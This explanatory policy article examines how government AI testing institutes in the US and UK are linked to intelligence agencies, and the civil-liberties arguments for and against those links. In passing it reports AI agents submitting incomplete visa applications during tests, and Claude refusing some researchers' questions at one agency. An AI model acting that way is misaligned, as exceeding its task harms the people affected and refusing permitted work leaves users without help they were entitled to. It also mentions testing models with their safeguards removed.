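# Civil liberties and mission creep when AI institutes are linked to intelligence agencies

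## How AI institutes and intelligence agencies are linked today

Since 2023, several governments have set up small civilian offices to test advanced AI models and advise on their risks, including Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Over the same period, AI models have become good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Intelligence agencies both use this skill and defend against it, and they now help decide how governments test the models.

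People disagree sharply about whether AI institutes should have ties to intelligence agencies. Critics fear that surveillance agencies could obtain records of how companies build AI and how the public uses it. They also fear that a civilian office could gradually become a security one, and that its findings could be classified. Defenders reply that the people who understand hostile states and offensive hacking work in those same agencies, so a government that kept its AI institute apart from them would face an AI emergency without much of the expertise it needs. Most of the disputed arrangements are recent. The American ones took their present shape between May and November 2026, and some are still changing.

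### Two kinds of body

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. CAISI sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST, on its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), describes its work in the field as research, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and the application of best practice. (The title is newer than the date. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI, and he told executive agencies on 29 September 2026 to use it in official communications, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. CAISI itself became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but the old name is easier to recognise.)

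CAISI cannot compel companies to do anything. It tests models that developers agree to hand over, and neither federal departments nor AI firms are legally required to act on its findings, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. Its funding this year is about $15 million, counting half of a two-year loan. AISI, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also lacks direct regulatory powers. It has nearly six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, and Transformer judged it the more influential of the two within its own government. Such institutes can test models that companies offer and report the results to ministers or the public, but they have no authority of their own to demand a company's internal records or intercept messages.

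An intelligence agency is a state body that collects and analyses secret information. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the US Defense Department, and Britain's GCHQ both specialise in signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic traffic. Their legal position is nearly the opposite of an institute's. The NSA works under Executive Order 12333 of 1981 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The government can use that Act, with a court's approval, to compel American communications companies to hand over data. GCHQ works under the Intelligence Services Act 1994 and the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. It needs a warrant issued by a minister and approved by a judicial commissioner to intercept communications.

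The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) heads the American intelligence community, advises the president, oversees the National Intelligence Program and coordinates the agencies' work. Jay Clayton has held the post since 3 August 2026. He is a corporate lawyer by background, and *Who is Jay Clayton?*, in Financial Express, reports that he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and worked as a federal prosecutor in New York.

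The United States and Britain place civilian cyber defence in different parts of government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects US civilian government networks. Its British equivalent, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency. An American institute can therefore, at least in principle, get expert help on hacking without involving an intelligence agency, while a British one can hardly do so.

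### Five forms of link

*Fusion* here means any standing arrangement that joins an AI institute to an intelligence agency. Such arrangements range from lending an engineer to putting the institute under new leadership, so it helps to separate five forms.

*Seconded staff* are people whom one body lends to the other. They bring skills and contacts, and return with what they have learned. A permanent change of employer has some of the same effects, though the person no longer answers to the old agency. In *joint testing*, both bodies examine the same model, perhaps with secret tools or in a secure building. This requires model access, which is permission to run a model and study its behaviour. Model access does not by itself reveal what other people have typed into the model, so a tester from an intelligence agency could probe a chatbot for weeks without seeing any of the public's conversations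 with it.

*Shared data* means that files pass between the two bodies. These may be test scores, reports of software flaws, developer logs (a company's internal records of training, testing and agent activity), or the prompts and account details of the company's users. Much of the civil-liberties argument depends on which of these are actually shared. *Tasking* means that one body decides what the other works on or sets the standard it works to. A *chain of command* goes further, because the head of the institute answers to an intelligence official or both answer to the same superior.

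An institute can have one of these links to an intelligence agency without the others. It may run tests alongside the agency for years without taking orders from it, and a change in the chain of command may not involve any transfer of data.

### The CAISI agreements of May 2026

Joint testing is the best-documented American link. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier ones, under which NIST was to get their major new models before and after public release. CAISI said the new agreements built on existing partnerships, which it had renegotiated to match directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. It also called itself the industry's main contact in the US government for testing.

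A test begins when a developer gives CAISI a model that the public cannot yet use. Developers frequently supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a commercial model refuse requests such as writing a working attack on a bank's servers. If the model keeps refusing, the evaluator learns how well the safeguards work but little about what the model could do without them. Removing the safeguards exposes the underlying capability, which is what national security officials want to measure. The government's version may therefore be considerably more dangerous than the commercial one.

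Evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's testing, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The NSA was among the taskforce's founding members in November 2024. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can try a model on secret material, such as an attack technique that an agency knows about but has not disclosed. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, and the agreements allow further assessment after a model goes on sale.

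The announcement mentions models, feedback and "information-sharing", but does not mention user data, either to allow or to forbid its transfer. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed the section on these agreements from its website the same month without explanation. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

### What Executive Order 14409 puts in the NSA's hands

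On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order is mostly about defending government networks, but Section 3 ties model testing to an intelligence agency.

In the order, Trump gave three officials 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The officials were the Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War (the Defense Secretary's current secondary title), acting through the Director of the NSA; and the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the Director of CISA. They were to consult the White House Chief of Staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science and technology assistant; and the Commerce Secretary, through the Director of NIST. The order does not name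 CAISI.

The tests are used to set a threshold, and a model above it becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science and technology assistant, the Director of CISA and, where appropriate, other representatives of the Department of War. The order does not require the NSA to consult NIST, though it does not prevent the agency from doing so.

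The order is slightly ambiguous about who decides whether a given model meets the threshold. The phrase "such a determination" follows a sentence about determining the threshold itself, so read strictly, the order has the NSA Director set the threshold but leaves open who applies it. Under a later clause, developers engage "the Federal Government" to find out whether their model qualifies. The more natural reading is that the NSA Director does both, since the threshold is secret and is of little use to anyone who cannot see it. Under either reading, the civilian testing institute does not decide.

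Developers who take part may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". This period is counted back from the release to those partners, not from the public launch. Trusted partners are organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. The order again names the recipient only as "the Federal Government", so the text alone does not establish that NSA staff will run the models themselves. The access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, which mainly protect the developer's secrets. The order has no provision on personal data and does not contain the word "privacy".

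All of this is voluntary, and Trump included a clause saying the section must not be read as creating a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service saw a possible gap if large developers stay away, and they warned those who join to expect more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Developers deciding whether to join will also know that the government has compulsory tools elsewhere. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested one of them days before that model went offline, but Transformer found that CAISI had little influence on the outcome.

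Two further measures connect intelligence agencies to AI companies without going through CAISI. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told the Treasury Secretary to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse, which companies join voluntarily, deals with who scans for software vulnerabilities, which vulnerabilities are real, and whose patches go out first. Then, in National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 of 5 June, Trump directed the DNI and the NSA's AI Security Center, along with the Defense and Energy Secretaries, to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, that work could include information sharing and joint testing.

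### The Super Intelligence Force

Until autumn 2026, the Director of the NSA was the highest intelligence official with a named role in AI testing. On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under a more senior official, Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to an earlier Washington Post report cited by Outlook India, intelligence agencies had sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models.

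Clayton leads the Force with three others: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office. Half of the leaders therefore come from intelligence and defence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. CISA is not on the Force, and experts told Geller that the Force could have trouble dealing with critical infrastructure operators as a result (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

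The Force is a coordinating body and has no laboratory. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Cybernews in *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, its charter gives it the tasks of reviewing AI risks along with the government's existing channels for reporting breaches and hacks, and recommending ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". An advisory charter of this kind creates no new surveillance powers and leaves the agencies' existing powers unchanged.

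Members adopted the charter at their first official meeting on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) treats that date as the start of a 120-day period, which would end on 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, members agreed to commission a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's previous AI czar, will lead the study. A group chaired by the DNI has therefore already set questions for civilian scientists, although they are presidential advisers and not CAISI's testers.

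The task force also divided up its work at the meeting. Michael heads a committee on reporting and response, Kupor heads one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson heads one on law enforcement and responsibility, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pledge that AI executives signed in September. In its account of the meeting, quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the White House promises consultation with civil liberties advocates, among others, and mentions no discussion of new laws or rules.

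Michael's committee matters most for data sharing. He is to develop a system through which AI companies give early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues" (a jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards). In the published wording, the warnings go "to the government", with no receiving office specified. A useful incident report could be a paragraph long, or it could include extracts from developer logs showing each step an AI agent took. The members have not announced which they want.

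The Force's leaders have still been firm with companies, telling them that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). In a first case, Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said on 17 October that "we immediately told Anthropic" to help those affected and patch their systems, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting.

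Nobody had imposed it by mid-November, IBTimes UK noted in *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. The Force met again on 12 November, when Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. Members also discussed how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to disclose AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. American companies already share cyber threat information with the government under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules, and it expires in December unless Congress acts, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The Justice Department also launched a task force against criminal and foreign misuse of AI on 5 November, in partnership with Clayton, as Engadget reported in *DOJ just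 launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

### Who CAISI answers to

CAISI still formally answers to the Commerce Department. In April this year, the White House removed one director after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

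In practice, CAISI's reporting line has been shifting towards the White House. The administration plans to move three senior CAISI officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the same two men to co-manage CAISI about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. In November, two former officials anonymously told the Associated Press, for *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

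Neither account puts CAISI under Clayton, and the institute is not an arm of the intelligence community. It is connected to the intelligence agencies through Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who helps manage CAISI, shares a working group with the DNI, and is among the officials the NSA Director consults on covered models. His office is part of the White House and is not an intelligence agency, but his three roles bring Commerce and the NSA a good deal closer than they used to be.

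### The United Kingdom

Britain's links are fewer and of an older kind. AISI has stayed in the science department, and its partners across government include the NCSC. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so this everyday technical partnership also links AISI to an intelligence agency, whether or not it involves secret material. Transformer mentions the partnership but doesn't describe what the two exchange.

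The other tie dates from September 2025, when a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became AISI's interim director. This was a career move rather than a secondment, so it gave GCHQ no formal say over the institute, but it put someone with an intelligence background in charge of a civilian body's priorities. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also has a second post, though not in intelligence, as the prime minister's adviser on AI.

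AI companies publish some of AISI's findings. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list vulnerabilities that AISI found. AISI and CAISI also have a memorandum of understanding to share research and model testing, which indirectly connects each institute to the other country's agencies. The connection is weak, as Transformer describes the agreement as holding "technically".

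The table lists the links by form. Several of the American entries are direct links between an intelligence agency and AI companies, in which CAISI has a minor role or none.

| Form | Country | Link | What is publicly known to pass through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | UK | Former GCHQ chief AI officer became AISI's interim director in September 2025 | Expertise and contacts; a change of job, not a loan |
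| Staff | US | Evaluators from other agencies may join CAISI's tests | Expertise, and sight of the models under test |
| Joint testing | US | CAISI's agreements with developers; the TRAINS Taskforce | Model access before and after release, often with reduced safeguards; feedback from other agencies |
| Joint testing | US | Voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days' access to covered models for "the Federal Government" |
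| Joint testing | UK | AISI's partnership with the NCSC, part of GCHQ | Cooperation on security; no particulars |
| Shared data | US | AI cybersecurity clearinghouse (Treasury, with the NSA and CISA) | Software vulnerabilities and patches; no stated role for CAISI |
| Shared data | US | Incident notices that the Super Intelligence Force is designing | Warnings of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks; level of detail undecided |
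| Tasking | US | NSA Director's decision on covered frontier models | A classified threshold; NIST advises on the design of the tests only |
| Tasking | US | Study that the DNI-led Force commissioned from the president's science advisers | Questions on three areas of risk |
| Chain of command | US | National Cyber Director helps to manage CAISI and shares a working group with the DNI | Management direction; no reported line from the DNI to CAISI |
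| Chain of command | UK | AISI answers to the science department | No formal GCHQ authority over the institute |

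## The case that the link endangers civil liberties

The critics say that AI companies hold unusually intimate records of what people think and worry about. Intelligence agencies tend to use whatever access they get, including for purposes that nobody approved. They work in secret, so the people they wrong seldom find out and cannot object. And anyone who expects the state to be watching will change what they ask and say, even if no official reads it. The critics conclude that a government should refuse to link its AI institute to intelligence agencies, or should restrict the link so that hardly anything can pass through it.

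The argument in this form is a composite. Different people hold different premises, and several of them were writing about a neighbouring subject.

### Who objects to what

Much of the published criticism concerns what intelligence agencies do with AI on data they already have. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the London campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, examines how British agencies use AI and how the law regulates that use. It concludes that the agencies work "with few guardrails or consequences". Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, has a similar worry about the Pentagon running commercial language models over data that it buys. A reader could agree with both and still let a GCHQ engineer help AISI test a model, and cutting AISI's ties would not stop GCHQ from using AI.

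Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects to the link itself. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) argues that Executive Order 14409 leaves the most consequential judgments about AI to an agency "whose core mission and culture are built around secrecy". She does not oppose government testing, but she wanted the order to set up a robust public standard for evaluating AI, and she points to CAISI's existing work with developers.

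The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, falls between the two. Its analyst Matthew Guariglia testified to a House subcommittee two days after Trump signed the order. Most of his testimony, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (Guariglia, 2026), was about AI-assisted surveillance, but he also opposed centralised control over developers and said they should be able to release models "without the need to ask the government for permission". This goes further than Hickok, since it would also rule out a compulsory civilian tester. Yet he granted that a model given the narrow job of finding flaws in critical infrastructure poses less risk to privacy than a general-purpose one that compiles information on citizens. The NSA's classified tests are about finding and exploiting flaws, although the models tested are general-purpose.

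### Intimate records

People ask chatbots about their symptoms, debts and marriages, often in whole sentences that explain why they are asking. American courts already treat much less explicit records as revealing. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant before the government could compel a phone company to hand over seven days of location history. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Court extended that reasoning to shorter periods, because even a brief trace could show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, as Patel explains in Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. A typed question about the psychiatrist presumably reveals more than a location record of the visit.

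Guariglia is concerned that a model can infer an "exceedingly intimate portrait" of a person's private life from scattered data. For example, it could work out that someone belongs to a particular mosque from their visits to its website, their reactions to its posts and their phone's location during services. Hickok is concerned about the training data, and notes that the government gains early access to systems trained on vast amounts of information about ordinary citizens.

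Neither point shows that an AI institute receives anyone's conversations. Access to a model does not include them, and questioning a model in the hope that it repeats some of its training data would be a clumsy way to look up a named person. The premise is therefore strong as a claim about what companies hold. Whether it counts against the link depends on what else the government receives with a model or an incident report.

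### What agencies have done with access

The fullest evidence that intelligence agencies use their access against domestic targets is fifty years old. In 1975, after press reports that the CIA had spied on the anti-war movement, the US Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the agencies. In its final report, published in 1976, the Church Committee found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters inside the United States over two decades, and that the FBI had tried to disrupt lawful political groups and discredit Martin Luther King Jr. The Army had kept files on about 100,000 Americans. According to Just Security, it used some 1,500 agents to monitor and infiltrate civil rights organisations, anti-war demonstrators and women's liberation groups.

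Of the cases the Church Committee examined, Project SHAMROCK is the closest to the present dispute. From 1945 to 1975, three telegraph companies gave the NSA and its military predecessors copies of international telegrams that passed through the United States. No court ordered the companies to do so, but they cooperated after officials assured them that they would not be prosecuted. The original aim was to read the messages of foreign governments, but in the 1960s analysts began to search the same telegrams for names on watch lists, which came to include American anti-war and civil rights activists. By the early 1970s, analysts were selecting about 150,000 messages a month. The committee said that all its findings showed a "tendency of intelligence activities to expand beyond their initial scope".

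Defenders of the agencies can fairly answer that this happened before most of the modern law existed. Congress responded with permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which set up a special court to approve surveillance. But the NSA later collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, as Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* notes, and for most of that time it had the special court's approval. Congress reformed the programme and then closed it, but only after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents to the press in 2013.

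Patel's more recent example is data that agencies buy. The agencies hold that *Carpenter* applies only when the government compels a company to produce records, so they buy location and browsing data from brokers without a warrant. The US military's Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. The Pentagon's chief technology officer maintains that law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. Patel replies in Just Security that this depends on what counts as surveillance, and that the Pentagon does not count its data purchases. She adds in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, also in Just Security, that it does not count foreign intelligence programmes that sweep up Americans' messages either, on the ground that they do not target Americans.

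There is a reasonable case for some of this buying. According to The Spokesman-Review, government task forces have warned for decades that American intelligence would fall behind without openly available data about adversaries. The purchases support the premise that agencies stretch the access they have. But an agency that can buy records of people's movements and browsing histories in bulk hardly needs CAISI to get them, so cutting the link while leaving the data market alone would do little to protect civil liberties.

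Guariglia raises a danger that does not depend on user data. The NSA attacks computer systems as well as defending them, so when it learns of a software flaw, it may keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. It did this with the flaw behind EternalBlue, a hacking tool that hostile groups later obtained and used. An agency that helps test powerful models will presumably see many new flaws. Guariglia does not apply the argument to CAISI, and his main point is that keeping flaws secret is becoming less worthwhile, because anyone with a good model may soon find the same ones. If he is right, the NSA also has less reason to keep flaws found in testing secret.

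### Secrecy and the people affected

People cannot complain about an agency misusing their data if they do not know it has happened. The Supreme Court came close to making this a rule in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). It dismissed a challenge to warrantless foreign surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted, or was about to intercept, their messages. They could not get that evidence because the programme was secret.

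Guariglia warns of "merging proprietary and government secrecy", in which a company's trade secrets and the state's classified material together keep plaintiffs and independent auditors from seeing how an AI system reached its result. Privacy International's researchers had to piece together their account of British practice from leaked documents, procurement notices and official statements. They also found that the British government exempts the intelligence agencies from many of the AI rules it does make.

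Hickok accepts that some of this secrecy has a sound purpose. Publishing a test of hacking ability, for example, would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. Judges and legislative committees can also examine secret work on the public's behalf, as happens with GCHQ's interception warrants, so the affected person is not the only possible check. But companies send incident reports to the government voluntarily, and nobody needs to ask a judge first. The critics are right that misuse would be hard to discover, but they have not shown that it happens.

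### What people stop asking

In law, a chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or reading for fear of the consequences. It is hard to measure because it concerns things people did not do. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for it in *Chilling Effects* (2016) by comparing Wikipedia traffic before and after the Snowden disclosures of June 2013.

Penney chose 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on terrorism, using keywords the Department of Homeland Security had listed for monitoring social media. He applied an interrupted time-series analysis to their monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014. This method fits a trend to the months before an event, then tests whether the level or slope changes afterwards. Both changed after the disclosures. Views had climbed to about 3 million a month just beforehand, fell to about 2.2 million within two months, and were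 still below 2.5 million at the end of the period. Traffic to comparison groups of less sensitive articles did not fall in the same way, so a general decline in Wikipedia reading is a poor explanation.

The study relies on page counts, which cannot show who stopped reading or why. Public interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 may have pushed up traffic shortly before the point where Penney looked for a drop. Most importantly for AI institutes, the readers had just learned of mass surveillance from weeks of front-page reporting, while few chatbot users have heard of the TRAINS Taskforce. The study makes it plausible that people would ask chatbots fewer sensitive questions if they believed an intelligence agency could read them, but it does not show that a testing arrangement would create that belief.

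On this premise, the harm can occur without any misuse. A false rumour that the NSA reads chat logs could discourage someone from asking about a sexually transmitted infection or an extremist group as much as a true one could. Proof that no user data is shared would help only if the public heard it and believed it. The critics' own warnings may add slightly to this effect.

### Access as leverage over companies

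The worry about leverage concerns developers more than their users. Under Executive Order 14409, officials help choose the "trusted partners" that receive a powerful model early. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who told The Register that such moves could lead to "potential weaponization against companies" in conflict with the administration. Hickok similarly fears that the administration can now pick winners and losers. The secret threshold makes this worse, because a company cannot easily contest a judgment based on a standard it may not see.

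One reply is that joining is voluntary, so a company that distrusts the arrangement can stay out. How reassuring that is depends on what happens to companies that refuse. Londoño's critics and allies have a recent case to argue over.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The usage policy for military work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic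 gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic described this as a judgment about what its models could safely do and what lawmakers had failed to foresee. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that where AI-driven mass surveillance is legal, this is only because the law "has not yet caught up". According to a New York Times report relayed by The Spokesman-Review, the company had agreed that the NSA could use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but balked at a request to collect and analyse commercial bulk data on Americans. Patel is concerned about the same kind of purchased data.

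Pentagon officials framed the issue as one of command. They argued that surveillance law already protects Americans and that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military decisions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, points in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the maker of a mission-critical system keeps control over its lawful uses. A commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will not refuse in the middle of an operation.

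On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label under two statutes.

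Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions on much the same record. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. In her view, the Pentagon could choose another vendor but could not punish a critic. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security days before he called it a danger, and that officials were still discussing work with its newer model, Mythos.

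In September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the label under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that it requires no hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found the Pentagon's concern reasonable because Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, they also concluded that the label was a response to the refused contract term and not to Anthropic's public advocacy. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

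The Pentagon can currently keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts under the second statute, but Lin's injunction blocks the label under the first. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the petition on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged that the court would probably grant it. EFF and the Cato Institute had joined the same brief supporting Anthropic, and the American Civil Liberties Union had filed another, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

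The dispute is good evidence that a government will press an AI company hard over surveillance limits, but weaker evidence against linking AI institutes to intelligence agencies. The Pentagon acted as a customer, CAISI had no reported part in the dispute, and Hegseth would have had both statutes available even if no intelligence agency had ever tested a model. Other companies have also negotiated limits. OpenAI, for example, excluded the NSA from its Pentagon contract, as Tech Policy Press noted.

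A link creates more situations in which a company needs officials' goodwill. A strict privacy rule would not fix this, because companies would still need that goodwill even if no personal data changed hands. Separating the people who test models from the people who buy them and punish suppliers would help more, but the United States has not done so. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei for the Pentagon and wrote the memorandum justifying the supply chain label, now leads the Super Intelligence Force's work on how AI companies report their own failures to the government.

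## The case that crisis response needs close ties

Supporters of close ties worry that, in an AI emergency, the government will have most of the facts it needs, but in separate offices whose staff have never met and may not share what they know. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) gives the fullest version of this case. Hersman, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which deals with weapons of mass destruction.

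Supporters of close ties argue that a civilian AI institute is good at measuring what a model can do but lacks much of what it would need in an emergency. It lacks secret intelligence about what hostile states and groups are attempting, cleared staff and secure facilities, authority to act on a threat, and people on duty around the clock. Intelligence agencies have these things, or at least far more of them. All four take months or years to build, so supporters conclude that a government that wants its institute to have them in a crisis must connect it to the agencies beforehand.

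### Who wants closer ties, and how close

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue between companies and government, MeriTalk reported in October, which would let officials know about each advance without holding developers back. In a CNBC interview covered in Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, he named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries with serious AI capabilities and said AI "amplifies" existing threats to services such as water and electricity. These remarks were about what companies should tell the government, and he did not say how much CAISI and the intelligence agencies should tell each other.

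Clayton also wants the government to be "the cop on the beat". But engineers will say less to an official who may punish their employer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that confusing different kinds of information channel can damage a collaborative safety culture. Hersman proposes a firewall to stop officials from using shared threat data for regulatory punishment or law enforcement.

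The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that his agency wanted "access to all the models" on the market. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, connected the remark to the new voluntary testing programme. But according to ExecutiveGov, Kosiba was also talking about getting the best systems for the NSA's own work, so his support for access was partly unrelated to emergencies. He added that a person would always "double-, triple-check" that the agency was complying with the law. Two months earlier, Trump had directed the FBI and the DNI's office to build "deep, proactive" relationships with leading AI companies (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026).

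Civilian testers make the case more cautiously. When CAISI announced its May agreements, its then director, Chris Fall, called rigorous measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI and its national security implications". This supports the institute's own work, although the agreements let other agencies take part. In Britain, AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduced a post written jointly with the NCSC about using AI to harden systems and detect threats. In the UK government's *Open Letter to Businesses on AI Cyber Threats*, published in April 2026, ministers warned companies about AI-enabled attacks. They relied on AISI's finding that Anthropic's Mythos was substantially better at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, published his own warning in the Financial Times at the same time, according to Wired-Gov's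 *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). This is the least troubling kind of cooperation because both bodies were addressing the public.

The think tanks disagree about how close the ties should be. *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino's memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes making the DNI's office the "federal fusion point" for information about AI risk. Intelligence agencies would contribute classified threat reports, and CAISI would contribute what it learns from companies and outside evaluators. Hersman proposes a separate centre for classified exchanges between government and AI companies, starting with biological risks. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) at the Center for a New American Security, proposes that CAISI itself lead the government's work on AI risk, with CISA's response plans as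 the starting point for emergencies. One can therefore accept most of the argument for preparation without wanting an intelligence official in charge.

### What the institute lacks

Secret knowledge can help an evaluator choose what to test. Suppose a hostile weapons programme is stuck on one step in producing a pathogen. A model's ability to help with that step then matters more than its general skill at biology, but only an intelligence agency is likely to know which step it is. The Hoover Institution argues more broadly that the United States has to work out what its most dangerous enemies can do with AI, and that testing American products for safety will not reveal this.

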